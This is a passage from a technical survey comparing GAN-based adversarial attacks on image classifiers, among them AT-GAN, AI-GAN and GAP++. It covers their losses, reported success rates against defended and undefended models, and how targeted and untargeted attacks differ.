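
Wang and colleagues tested four classifier architectures on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing. Each architecture had one version with ordinary training and three with adversarial training. The table gives the success rates for one architecture on MNIST.

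| Training of the victim | PGD | Latent search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 57.3% | 98.7% |
| With FGSM examples | 92.6% | 34.3% | 97.5% |
| With FGSM examples from several models | 85.1% | 36.6% | 96.7% |
| With PGD examples | 5.9% | 40.4% | 91.4% |

Across all four architectures, AT-GAN's success rate was between 90.0% and 99.9% on MNIST and between 88.9% and 99.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training, which nearly stopped PGD in the last row, lowered AT-GAN's rate only slightly. One reason is that PGD could only make changes within a bound of 0.3, the kind the defence trains against, while AT-GAN had no such bound.

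Wang and colleagues' much lower figures for latent search are probably not comparable with the 85.2% that Song and colleagues reported against a PGD-trained MNIST network. Wang and colleagues' figures appear to be the share of searches that fooled the victim, with no human check, whereas the 85.2% came from human labels on images that had already fooled the victim.

The AT-GAN paper makes three criticisms of latent search. It keeps $z$ near its starting point, which limits the variety of the images. It fails from some starting points and must try again. It is also slow, taking more than 15 minutes to make 1,000 examples, compared with 0.2 seconds for AT-GAN and 0.3 seconds for FGSM. The speed criticism holds for an attacker who needs enough images to offset the training time. The variety criticism also applies partly to AT-GAN, since $L_d$ ties every image to the one that the original generator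 produces from the same $z$.

Wang and colleagues also found some of the latent search's Fashion-MNIST images unrealistic. But they set the weight of the search's class-head penalty to zero, which Song and colleagues did only for MNIST, so the comparison may have left out the part of the attack that would have helped most with clothing.

The paper also argues that AT-GAN's images have almost the same distribution as real ones, because the first generator reproduces the real data under ideal conditions and the second stays close to the first. The results contradict this if the images still show their source classes. The ordinary classifier in the table correctly labels 99.1% of real test digits, so it would label about 99% of AT-GAN's digits correctly if they followed the same distribution. It labels only 1.3% of them correctly. An image can be close in pixel values to a typical real image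 without being typical itself.

The Oxford team objected to $L_d$ for other reasons. It keeps the generator close to ordinary images, which could limit the attack against classifiers built to resist small changes, but it doesn't guarantee that any image stays within a given distance. Their own method keeps the GAN loss throughout, which lets the generator produce quite different images as long as they look real. They also criticised AT-GAN's lack of a human study. AT-GAN's success rates assume that every image still shows its source class, which the Oxford team's own results make unlikely.

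### Retraining without a class head

In *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, Yu, Song and Lu (2019) based two attacks on the plain conditional GAN. They tested both on ordinary classifiers to which they had full access.

CGAN-F starts from a trained conditional GAN and adds a loss that trains the generator to make the victim classifier output the target class. This loss makes generated images easier to tell from real ones, which gives the discriminator an advantage. To offset that advantage, the discriminator receives generated images with the target label on most steps, while real images keep their own labels. At regular intervals, training returns to the usual labels for one step so that people can still recognise the source class in the generated images.

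CGAN-Adv splits the work in two. One part of the generator draws an image $x'$ and another draws a perturbation $r$ for it. The final image is a weighted average:

$$x_f = \frac{x' + p\,r}{1 + p}$$

With $p = 0.25$, the image has a weight of 80% and the perturbation 20%. Dividing by $1 + p$ keeps the result within the valid pixel range, which a plain sum could exceed. Another loss controls the average size of the perturbation.

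Yu and colleagues noticed that even a small perturbation can wipe out an important part of an image. They therefore added the term

$$\log\big(1 - D(x_f \mid y)\big)$$

This is low when the discriminator accepts the final image as a real example of its source class $y$. A discriminator that receives labels can therefore replace the class head that Song and colleagues used.

Each generator learned a fixed map from source to target classes, as AT-GAN's notation also implies. Yu and colleagues drew two maps at random. The first, for example, maps 0 to "7", 1 to "3" and 2 to "9". Both maps send 5 to "8", so together they cover 19 of the 90 possible source-target pairs. An attacker who wanted a 0 to be classified as "4" would have to train another generator.

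CGAN-F worked better for classes with similar outlines, such as coat and pullover, than for dissimilar ones, such as trouser and sneaker. CGAN-Adv's images looked better and kept details such as the patterns on shirts and the holes in sandals. These are judgements from sample images, and the paper has no table of success rates. The victim misclassified every CGAN-Adv image shown, but those samples aren't enough to tell how often the attack fails.

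CGAN-Adv's only measured advantage is speed. In Yu and colleagues' test, it took 13 milliseconds per image, while FGSM took 53 on MNIST and 61 on Fashion-MNIST, making CGAN-Adv four to five times as fast. Wang and colleagues' FGSM needed only about 0.3 milliseconds per image, so the absolute times depend heavily on the hardware and on how many images the attacker processes together.

The Oxford team likewise found that their class head helped training converge but was not necessary. They could therefore use BigGAN, a strong ImageNet generator that has no class head and so could not be used directly with Song and colleagues' class-head penalty. When they retrained BigGAN for an untargeted attack on a ResNet-152, more than 99% of the images fooled the classifier within 40 steps, compared with the 100,000 steps needed to train BigGAN from scratch.

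Named targets such as "slug" and "church" were harder. The team typically needed about 100 steps before more than 10% of the images received the target label, and image quality suffered, with the Inception score typically falling from 70 to 12. The team speculated that much longer retraining would let the discriminator restore some of the lost realism. They did not ask people to label the ImageNet pictures, so some of those that received the target label may no longer show their source class.

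## AI-GAN: one perturbation generator for every target class

AdvGAN needs a separate generator for each target class. AI-GAN, short for "Attack-Inspired GAN", gives its generator the target class along with the image, so one trained generator can target any class. Tao Bai and colleagues, who developed AI-GAN, argued that perturbing existing images is more practical than searching latent vectors when the attacker has to start from a particular picture. To attack a face-recognition system, for example, an attacker searching latent vectors would first have to find one that reproduces the face.

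The name AI-GAN refers to two designs. The earlier one, in *AI-GAN*, trains in two stages. The later one, in *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems*, drops the two-stage training and adds a class head to the discriminator, as in an AC-GAN.

### One training step with the class head

The later design has a generator $G$, a frozen victim $f$, a discriminator with a class head $c$, and a PGD attack that runs during training. One step goes as follows:

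1. Draw a training image $x$ with true class $y$, and a target class $t$.
2. The generator produces a perturbation, which gives the perturbed image $x' = x + G(x, t)$.
3. The victim and the discriminator both evaluate $x'$, and the generator updates its weights.
4. A seven-step untargeted PGD attack on $x$ produces a second altered image, $x_{\text{PGD}}$.
5. The discriminator and class head update their weights using $x$, $x'$ and $x_{\text{PGD}}$.

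The source loss works as in an AC-GAN, with "clean" and "perturbed" in place of "real" and "fake":

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{clean} \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{perturbed} \mid x')]$$

The class head learns to give both kinds of altered image their true class:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}[\log c(y \mid x')] + \mathbb{E}[\log c(y \mid x_{\text{PGD}})]$$

The discriminator and class head maximise $L_S + L_C$. Clean images appear only in the source loss $L_S$, so the class head never trains on them, unlike the class head in an ordinary AC-GAN.

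The generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_f(t \mid x')] + \mathbb{E}[\log c(t \mid x')] - L_S$$

The three terms reward the generator for making the victim output the target class, making the class head output the target class, and making the perturbed image look clean.

Suppose the image is a 3 and the target is 7. The victim gives the perturbed image a 60% probability of being a 7, the class head gives it 20%, and the discriminator gives a 70% probability that the image has been perturbed. The image then adds $\log 0.6 + \log 0.2 - \log 0.7 = -0.51 - 1.61 + 0.36 = -1.76$ to the generator's objective. The victim already classifies the image as a 7, so most of the possible improvement would come from raising the class head's probability for 7.

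In their experiments, Bai and colleagues used AdvGAN's margin loss with $\kappa = 0$, presumably in place of the victim's loss term. Once the victim outputs the target class, the margin loss no longer gives the generator a gradient, but the class head's term still would if it stayed as written.

### A class head that resists the attack

This reverses the class head's job in Song and colleagues' latent search, where it helps to keep an image in its source class.

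Bai and colleagues chose this design because an extra task can help a network with its main one, and because a class head that resists attacks should force the generator to find stronger perturbations. They also expected a robust discriminator to make training faster and more stable. Training on PGD images makes the discriminator robust, as in ordinary adversarial training. Their description doesn't specify which network PGD attacks, but it is probably the class head, since the purpose is to train that part adversarially.

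The class head might also make perturbations transfer better, although Bai and colleagues did not spell this out. A perturbation that fools two different classifiers is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. But having to fool both could damage the image, because the surest way to make a robust classifier label a 3 as a 7 may be to draw part of a 7. This version also drops AdvGAN's hinge loss, so the main safeguard is the limit on perturbation size, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the photographs. Neither paper reports having people label the images.

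### The pre-trained encoder

The generator begins with an encoder, which compresses the image into a short list of features. Bai and colleagues trained this part in advance, without class labels, using a contrastive loss. In the usual form of this method, each of $N$ images appears in two randomly altered versions, such as different crops. For the two versions $i$ and $j$ of one image, with feature lists $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

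$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures the similarity of two feature lists, and $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum runs over all the other versions in the batch. Two images give four versions, and if version $i$ has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 to each of the other two, the loss is 0.47. If all three similarities are equal, it is 1.10. Training therefore makes the features of one picture's two versions similar and keeps them distinct from the features of other pictures.

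The encoder then has useful features before the attack training starts. Bai and colleagues added this step to make the method work on larger image sets. They suggested that it also improves transfer, because the attack acts more on features than on single pixels, but they did not report a run without it.

### The earlier two-stage design

The early version of AI-GAN addressed a different problem, which was that Bai and colleagues found AdvGAN difficult to train when they simply added the target class to its inputs. They solved this by showing the generator successful attacks first.

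In the first stage, a 40-step PGD attack makes a targeted example $A(x, t)$ for each training image. The discriminator learns to tell these from the generator's images:

$$\mathbb{E}_x \log D(A(x,t)) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x,t))\big)$$

To fool the discriminator, the generator has to produce images that resemble PGD's. After ten epochs, the clean image $x$ replaces $A(x,t)$, and training continues much as in AdvGAN, with the same three kinds of loss. This second stage makes the perturbations less visible.

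On MNIST, AI-GAN reached a 90% success rate in fewer epochs than the AdvGAN with a target input. Counting epochs favors AI-GAN, however, because PGD slows its first stage to about 300 seconds per epoch, compared with 37 in the second stage and 35 for AdvGAN. The ten PGD epochs therefore took about 3,000 seconds, enough time for AdvGAN to run about 86 epochs.

AI-GAN's time saving is clearer when compared with training a separate generator for each target class. At these speeds, 200 epochs take about 10,000 seconds for AI-GAN and 7,000 seconds for one AdvGAN. Training ten AdvGANs for 200 epochs each, one per digit, would take about 70,000 seconds.

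### Results on undefended classifiers

The longer paper reports an average success rate over the ten target classes for each victim. The table also gives AdvGAN's results as Xiao and colleagues reported them and as the AI-GAN paper reprints them. All the attacks are targeted, and both AI-GAN and AdvGAN used dynamic distillation in the black-box rows.

| Setting | Victim | AI-GAN | AdvGAN, original figures | AdvGAN, as reprinted |
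|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | MNIST, model A | 99.14% | 97.9% | 97.90% |
| White-box | MNIST, model B | 98.50% | 98.3% | 98.30% |
| White-box | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 95.39% | 94.7% | 99.30% |
| White-box | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.84% | 99.3% | 94.70% |
| Black-box | MNIST, model A | 96.04% | 93.4% | 93.40% |
| Black-box | MNIST, model B | 94.95% | 94.0% | 94.00% |
| Black-box | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 79.65% | 78.5% | 81.80% |
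| Black-box | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 75.94% | 81.8% | 78.50% |

Model B here has the architecture that Xiao and colleagues called model C, so the MNIST figures match. On CIFAR-10, the reprinted figures appear to be swapped between the two victim models in both the white-box and black-box settings. The reprinted figures put AdvGAN ahead on the ResNet and AI-GAN ahead on the Wide ResNet in the white-box test, and AdvGAN ahead on both in the black-box test. The original figures instead put AI-GAN about one point ahead on the ResNet in both settings, and AdvGAN 3.5 to 5.9 points ahead on the Wide ResNet.

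AdvGAN's much lower success rate in the tests by Xie and colleagues suggests that small gaps between separately trained networks mean little.

The two-stage version allows a fairer comparison, because Bai and colleagues ran AI-GAN and AdvGAN on the same victim models. AI-GAN succeeded on 99.38% and 99.71% of images against the two MNIST models, compared with 98.67% and 99.18% for AdvGAN. On CIFAR-10, AI-GAN scored 96.07% against a ResNet18 and 96.86% against a ResNet34, compared with 95.65% and 97.68% for AdvGAN. (One table prints AdvGAN's averages under AI-GAN's class-by-class rates, so the AI-GAN figures given here are the averages of those rates.) AI-GAN's one generator did about as well as AdvGAN's ten, which matters most to an attacker who wants a choice of target.

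With the class-head design, the attack's success rate varied more by target class against the Wide ResNet (88.91% to 98.91%) than against the ResNet (94.34% to 95.90%).

AI-GAN generated 1,000 examples in less than 0.01 seconds, the same as AdvGAN, while a 20-step PGD attack took 0.7 seconds. The times for AI-GAN and AdvGAN exclude training.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

AI-GAN also worked with more classes. On CIFAR-100, a single generator covered all 100 targets, with an average success rate of 90.48% against a ResNet20 and 87.76% against a ResNet32.

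Bai and colleagues tested AI-GAN on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and it succeeded on 92.9% of images against a ResNet18. In one example, the ResNet18 labelled a street sign "toy dog". They left out the full set of 1,000 classes because adversarial training on it takes too much computing power. The class head needs this training, so the part of AI-GAN meant to strengthen the attack also makes it harder to scale up.

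The AI-GAN paper reports no results for other attacks on either image set. Its results show that AI-GAN can handle 50 or 100 target classes, but they don't show that the class head or the encoder made this possible.

### Results on adversarially trained classifiers

Bai and colleagues used the same three defences as Xiao and colleagues, and the attacker again did not know about them. The table gives the success rates from the longer paper.

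| Victim | Attack | FGSM training | Ensemble training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | AI-GAN | 23.85% | 12.17% | 10.90% |
| | AdvGAN | 8.00% | 6.30% | 5.60% |
| MNIST, model B | AI-GAN | 20.94% | 10.73% | 13.12% |
| | AdvGAN | 18.70% | 13.50% | 12.60% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | AI-GAN | 9.85% | 12.48% | 9.57% |
| | AdvGAN | 10.19% | 8.96% | 9.30% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | AI-GAN | 10.17% | 11.32% | 9.91% |
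| | AdvGAN | 9.86% | 9.07% | 8.99% |

AI-GAN has the higher rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but its margins on CIFAR-10 are small and depend on which figures are used for AdvGAN. The AdvGAN figures for MNIST match those that Xiao and colleagues published, but the CIFAR-10 figures are lower than the published ones, and the published ones are higher than AI-GAN's in all six cases. The defended networks were probably different, so neither set of figures is enough to determine which attack is stronger.

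Many of these rates are close to 10%, which may be no success at all. The text of the longer paper says that the target is never the true class, but its training algorithm draws $t$ from all the classes. *AI-GAN* says only that the targets are random. Suppose the tests also drew $t$ evenly from all ten classes, and counted every image that the victim assigned to $t$. A classifier that never made a mistake would then score

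$$P(f(x') = t) = P(y = t) = \frac{1}{10}$$

against itself, because one target in ten would be the correct answer. The same holds for a less accurate classifier, as long as the perturbation has no effect on its output. If the tests excluded such cases, a perfect classifier would score 0%, and a rate of 10% would be a modest but real success.

This is a calculation, and neither paper states how it scored such cases. It fits the Carlini and Wagner attack's black-box scores of 10.32%, 10.09%, 10.01% and 10.07% on the four victims, which are about what an attack with no effect would score. It does not fit some scores on the defended Wide ResNet, where FGSM scored as low as 0.10% and the Carlini and Wagner attack 0.00%, so the rows of the table may not all use the same definition.

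If matches with the true class did count, and every image already in the target class stayed there, the success rate $s$ on the remaining images would follow from

$$\text{reported rate} = 0.1 + 0.9\,s$$

The correction would lower the highest rate in the table from 23.85% to 15.4%, and a rate of 12.17% to 2.4%. It would barely change the results for undefended models, where 95.39% would become 94.9%.

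The two-stage version did much better against the same kinds of defence, with success rates of 17.7% to 45.7%, compared with 9.0% to 29.3% for AdvGAN. Against the defended versions of MNIST model A, its success rates were 40.0% to 45.5%, compared with 10.90% to 23.85% for the class-head version. Bai and colleagues also tested it as a black-box attack on defended models, where it succeeded 15.2% to 32.9% of the time and beat AdvGAN in five of six comparisons.

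### Is the class head necessary?

Neither paper measures the effect of the class head separately. Bai and colleagues did not train the later design without the class head, without the PGD images, or with a class head trained on clean images. The training comparison with AdvGAN tested the two-stage method, which has no class head.

The two designs can be compared only roughly, though both attacked the same two MNIST architectures. Success rates on undefended networks were slightly lower with the class head, at 99.14% and 98.50%, than without it, at 99.38% and 99.71%. The encoder, training schedule and other settings also differed, so the class head may not be the cause. The results without the class head show that a single generator can reach every target digit without one.

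Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GAP++*, used an even simpler design, with neither a class head nor a discriminator. The generator takes the image and the target label, and training minimises the victim's cross-entropy $\mathcal{H}$ over every wrong target:

$$\sum_x \sum_{t \neq f(x)} \mathcal{H}\big(f(x + G(x,t)), t\big)$$

To keep the perturbation $\delta$ within the bound, the method multiplies it by $\min(1, \varepsilon / \|\delta\|)$. This leaves small perturbations unchanged and shrinks large ones to the limit, so the loss needs no penalty on size. The same generator can also make untargeted attacks, with a list of zeros in place of the target label. For these attacks, it learns to push the victim model's prediction toward the class to which that model assigns the lowest probability. Training took half an hour on two graphics processors.

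The longer AI-GAN paper mistakenly lists GAP++ among generators that can aim at only one target at a time. GAP++ was designed to handle many targets.

However, the evidence that GAP++ hits its targets is weak. Mao and colleagues compared it with GAP, an earlier attack that needs one generator per target. A single GAP++ generator matched five GAP generators, but both attacks had very low success rates. For five target digits on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the rates were 11.6% to 13.3% for GAP++ and 11.5% to 12.5% for the GAP generators on their own targets.

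The scoring problem appears here too. FGSM's success rate was about 11% in the same test, although the victim still classified 93.4% of FGSM's images correctly. The victim misclassified only 6.6% of them, so the 11% must include images that already belonged to the target class. GAP's rates do not fit that way of counting, which makes the table hard to interpret.

The untargeted results are clearer. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, GAP++ reduced the accuracy of three classifiers to between 33.7% and 44.3%, compared with 41.4% to 47.5% for GAP. Learning many targets at once did not weaken the attack, and Mao and colleagues thought that learning the tasks together might even improve performance on each. They acknowledged that the perturbations transferred poorly to other classifiers. Training the generator to fool a second network as well, such as AI-GAN's class head, might help most with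 transfer.

### Explaining a classifier of brain activity

A generator that can move an input to any class can be used to explain a classifier as well as attack it. In *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer*, Matsui, Taki and colleagues (2022) built one to explain the decisions of a brain scan classifier. The classifier takes a flattened map of activity in the cortex and predicts which of seven tasks the person was doing, such as moving, gambling or listening to language, with about 92% accuracy.

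Their generator takes a map and a target task, and outputs a similar map that the classifier assigns to that task. The difference between the two maps explains the original classification by showing which areas would have needed more or less activity to change it.

The design comes from StarGAN, a network that converts images between several classes and whose discriminator has a class head. Matsui and colleagues added a loss from the classifier under study. The generator minimises

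$$L_{\text{real}} + L_{\text{head}} + 10\,L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{classifier}}$$

The first term makes the map look real. The second and fourth are low when the class head and the classifier assign the map to the target task. The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ is low when the generator can turn the new map back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

As in AI-GAN, the generator has to satisfy two classifiers at once. But this class head learns only from real maps, so it does not learn to resist the generator. Its loss term rewards maps that have the features of the target task, which an explanation is meant to show. An attacker would want to avoid those features so that people still see the source class.

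The classifier assigned all 518 test maps to the target for six of the tasks and 512 for the seventh. Because the generator had trained against the same classifier, these results are less impressive, and a comparison with a simpler method is more useful. Among 478 maps that the classifier had labelled correctly, the generator changed the label to a randomly chosen wrong task in 476, while adding the average difference between the two tasks' maps did so in only 4.

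Matsui and colleagues also applied the generator to all 40 maps that the classifier had got wrong, and the classifier then labelled every one correctly. It had originally labelled one map from an emotion task as a social task. The generator's correction added activity at the back of the brain, in areas that process basic visual information. Matsui and colleagues concluded that the classifier had probably learned to recognise the pictures used in the emotion task rather than emotional processing.

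Such explanations can also pick up features that have little to do with the brain. When Matsui and colleagues applied the generator to a map eight times in a row with the same target, a faint texture appeared that did not look like real activity. They extracted 12 such textures and added them to other maps. The maps looked almost unchanged, but on average the classifier assigned 55% of them to the texture's task, compared with the 14% expected by chance. They linked the textures to the classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples.

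## What changes when the attacker must hit a chosen class

AdvGAN, AI-GAN and the latent search differ in so many ways that their success rates are weak evidence of how much harder it is to hit a chosen class. The losses of targeted and untargeted attacks show the added difficulty more directly.

### Three losses

Let $p_k$ be the victim's probability for class $k$ and $z_k$ its logit. For an image of class $y$, an attacker who knows the victim can minimise any of these:

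$$\log p_y \quad \text{(lower the true class)}$$

$$z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k \quad \text{(raise the best wrong class)}$$

$$-\log p_t \quad \text{(raise the target)}$$

Only the last loss needs a chosen target. In this example, the image is a 3, the target is 7, and the victim model has only four digit classes. The table shows how a small step on each loss would change the four logits, up to a constant factor.

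| Digit | Victim's probability | Lower the true class | Raise the best wrong class | Raise the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true class) | 0.70 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.70 |
| 8 | 0.20 | +0.20 | +1 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 7 (target) | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.98 |

Lowering the probability of the true class, 3, mostly raises the probability of an 8, which receives two-thirds of the upward push because it is already the most probable wrong digit. An untargeted attacker would accept an 8, but the targeted loss pushes the 8 down. The targeted attack also has a larger gap to close, since the logit for the target, 7, is 3.56 below the logit for 3, while the logit for 8 is $\log(0.70/0.20) = 1.25$ below it.

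The attacker changes pixels and not logits, so the most probable wrong class isn't always the nearest one. If the victim is roughly linear around the image, the smallest Euclidean change that lifts class $k$ level with the true class has length

$$d_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_2}$$

If the denominator is 1 for the 8 and 3 for the 7, the lengths are 1.25 and 1.19, so the 7 needs a slightly smaller change than the 8 to tie with the 3. DeepFool, an untargeted attack that Carlini and Wagner describe, starts from this linear approximation and corrects it step by step.

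When an attack lowers the true class's probability on a 1,000-class model, that probability spreads over the other 999 classes. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) describe the resulting "class drift", in which the perturbation moves the image toward one wrong class and then another, so some of the earlier changes are wasted. They studied attacks that use the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. One of these, Square Attack, tries random square patches on the image. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50, it succeeded on 85.0% of images when it lowered the true class's probability and 98.7% when it raised that of the most likely wrong class. It succeeded on 98.0% when it lowered the true class's probability for a few steps and then targeted whichever wrong class was leading.

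A target can therefore help even an attacker who doesn't need one, as long as it is chosen from the victim's outputs. In tests with a smaller budget, choosing the target this way raised the success of another attack, SimBA, from 43% to 70%. Targeting a random wrong class instead lowered SimBA's success to 14% and Square Attack's from 81% to 53%. Tariolle and Yger count any wrong label as a success, so these drops probably reflect only the effect of pushing in a poor direction, and an attacker who needed the random class itself would succeed no more often.

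On two adversarially trained networks, fixing the leading class as the target made no significant difference. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or failed through the final step, so there were few images where a better direction could help.

Generators also need different losses for untargeted and targeted attacks. In Li, Ma and Jiang's *AIM* (2025), the untargeted loss mainly pushes a network's internal features for the altered image away from those of the original, because distorting them is enough to cause some error. The targeted loss also pulls the features and logits towards those of a real photograph of the target class.

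### What success at one goal implies about the other

Since $t \neq y$, an image that the victim classifies as $t$ also meets the untargeted goal. But an untargeted success can fail the targeted goal, as when the victim classifies a 3 as an 8 and the target was 7.

The same relation holds for distances. If $d_t(x)$ is the smallest change that makes the victim output $t$, the smallest untargeted change is

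$$\min_{t \neq y} d_t(x)$$

Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack toward each wrong class and keeping the closest result. Within the same bound, a perfect targeted attack cannot succeed more often than a perfect untargeted one.

Real attacks don't always follow this rule. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that trying every wrong class in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted attack, because lowering the true class's score and raising another's are not exact opposites. Li and colleagues note that a targeted generator could also try every wrong class in turn. They did not test this, and the computation needed would grow with the number of classes.

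Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are "stronger", partly because they define the word differently. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks less powerful because the attacker has less control. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) calls untargeted attacks stronger because they lower accuracy more. In its tests on an undefended MNIST classifier, every targeted attack reduced accuracy by less than 3%, while untargeted versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack left accuracy below 1%.

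The choice of goal is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Carlini and Wagner's own targeted attack produced the chosen class on every MNIST image they tried, which would reduce accuracy to zero. Differences in attack settings or scoring probably explain much of the gap.

### Class pairs and training cost

With $K$ classes, an attacker can choose among $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of source and target. The table shows how many generators it takes to cover them all.

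| | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source–target pairs | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Generators with one fixed target (AdvGAN) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Generators with a fixed target for each source class (AT-GAN) | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Generators that take the target as an input (AI-GAN) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row follows because each source class has $K-1$ possible targets and each such generator covers one of them. For digits, nine generators are enough. One makes the victim classify each digit as the next digit, another as the digit two places on, and so on. An untargeted attacker needs only one generator, whatever the number of classes.

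If a generator with one fixed target takes time $C$ to train, covering all $K$ target classes takes $KC$. A single generator that accepts the target as an input trains in time $rC$, where $r$ depends on how much longer it needs, so it saves time whenever $r < K$. The two-stage AI-GAN's training times on MNIST give an $r$ of about 1.4, far below $K = 10$.

$r$ could rise with the number of classes, because the shared generator must split its training examples among more source-target pairs. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so 200 epochs with one target per image provide 10 million examples. A fixed-target generator would train on about 100,000 examples of each of its 99 pairs, while a shared generator would train on about 1,000 of each of its 9,900. The shared generator can still work well if training on one pair helps with others, and AI-GAN's success rate of about 90% on CIFAR-100 suggests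 that it does.

Testing every pair of source and target classes quickly becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. Song and colleagues collected five human labels for each of 100 images per pair, which required 45,000 labels for ten digits. The same design would require about 500 million labels for 1,000 classes. Researchers therefore test only a sample. Carlini and Wagner drew 100 random target classes on ImageNet, and AI-GAN's test on 50 ImageNet classes covered 2,450 pairs, about 0.25% of those possible with all 1,000 classes.

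With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal and equivalent losses, because $p_t = 1 - p_y$ and lowering the true class's probability raises the target's. A two-class test, such as Song and colleagues' test on faces, therefore cannot show whether an attack can hit a chosen class among several.

The survey *Security Matters* (2018) notes that network intrusion detection is mostly a two-class problem, so the attacker has no target to choose. The direction of the error can still matter. In Carlini and colleagues' malware detection example, a defender may care only about malicious programs classified as benign, not the reverse.

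### Near and distant targets

A targeted attack's results depend heavily on how the researchers choose the target. Carlini and Wagner define three cases:

- **Average case:** pick a wrong class at random.
- **Best case:** attack every wrong class and keep the easiest.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong class and keep the hardest.

The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations the attack needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack always reached the target class.

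| Image set | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The hardest target needed about twice as much change as the easiest on MNIST, three times as much on CIFAR-10 and seven times as much on ImageNet. The number of classes doesn't fully explain why this gap varies, since MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten. The ImageNet extremes come from a sample of 100 targets, so the true gap may be wider. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was already wrong on 20% of images, which need no change and so lower the best-case average. Leaving them out would raise that average from 0.17 to about 0.21.

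A distant target class lowers the success rate of weak attacks the most. On ImageNet, FGSM succeeded 100% of the time in the best case, 2% with random targets and 0% with the least likely class. The iterative version's success rates were 100%, 99% and 98%. FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the original image, which is probably a poor guide to a distant class.

Some pairs of classes are inherently hard to attack. Making a classifier read a 7 as a 6 was among the few MNIST attacks in which people could see the change, and Yu and colleagues had more trouble when the source and target clothes had different outlines. But a class that is hard to reach on one model may be easy on another. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* reports that AI-GAN's hardest target class on the Wide ResNet had a success rate of 88.91%. The same class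 reached 95.20% on the ResNet, where a different class was hardest.

Success can vary much more between target classes when the examples come from a surrogate. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), the success rate against a CIFAR-100 ResNet was 95.3% for the target "bicycle" and 14.6% for "road". According to the paper, this is because classifiers recognise some classes by colours or broad patterns that a perturbation cannot easily copy.

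*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) tries to restore an adversarial example's true label by attacking the altered image a second time, without a target. Examples from targeted attacks are harder to repair because they usually lie farther from the original image. The repair can fail when the classifier ranked the target class low for the original image. Other classes may then lie between the target class and the true class, and the second attack reaches one of them first.

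Physical attacks show a similar gap. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) attacked road-sign classifiers and found targeted attacks harder than untargeted ones. The untargeted attacks succeeded more than about 90% of the time in digital tests. However, they were tested on a larger sample of signs, so the two sets of results don't come from matched samples.

### When the image really becomes the target class

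If an attack aimed at "7" ends up drawing a real 7, the victim is right and the image is no longer adversarial.

A tight limit on the perturbation mostly prevents a targeted attack from turning the image into a real example of the target class. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median Euclidean distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image of another digit is a little under 9. Even the worst-case perturbations in Carlini and Wagner's tests averaged only 2.60.

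Carlini and colleagues say that an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should eventually succeed every time, if only by replacing the image with a real one from another class. They therefore recommend reporting how much such an attack changed the image instead of how often it succeeded. A generated image has no original to compare it with, so the evaluation has to rely on human labels.

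Untargeted attacks can also change what an image shows, but a targeted loss pushes the image toward the features of one particular class. The push is stronger when the target class is far from the original, because the image must have more of the target's features before the victim outputs that class. Tsai's masked loss limits this push by ignoring images that already fool the victim, but an image may have become a real 7 by the time the victim classifies it as one.

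A calculation shows how misleading the victim's output can be, even before any attack. Suppose a generator with the label "3" draws a 7 by mistake in 1% of its images. The victim correctly labels 99% of those as "7", and it mistakes 0.5% of the genuine 3s for a 7. Among the images that the victim labels "7", the share that still show a 3 is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.005}{0.99 \times 0.005 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = \frac{1}{3}$$

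Two-thirds of the apparent successes are generator errors. That fraction grows as the victim becomes more accurate. If the victim misclassified only 0.25% of the genuine 3s, only one in five apparent successes would be real. An attack should raise the share of real successes by making the victim misclassify more genuine 3s, but only someone who knows what the images show can tell whether it has.

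People can judge whether a targeted adversarial image still shows its source class by choosing among all the classes without knowing the attacker's target. Their answers separate images that still show the source class from those that now show the target class or are unreadable. A second classifier can't settle this, because if the target is "7" and it also outputs "7", either the image shows a 7 or the attack has fooled both models.

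### Which goal suits which test

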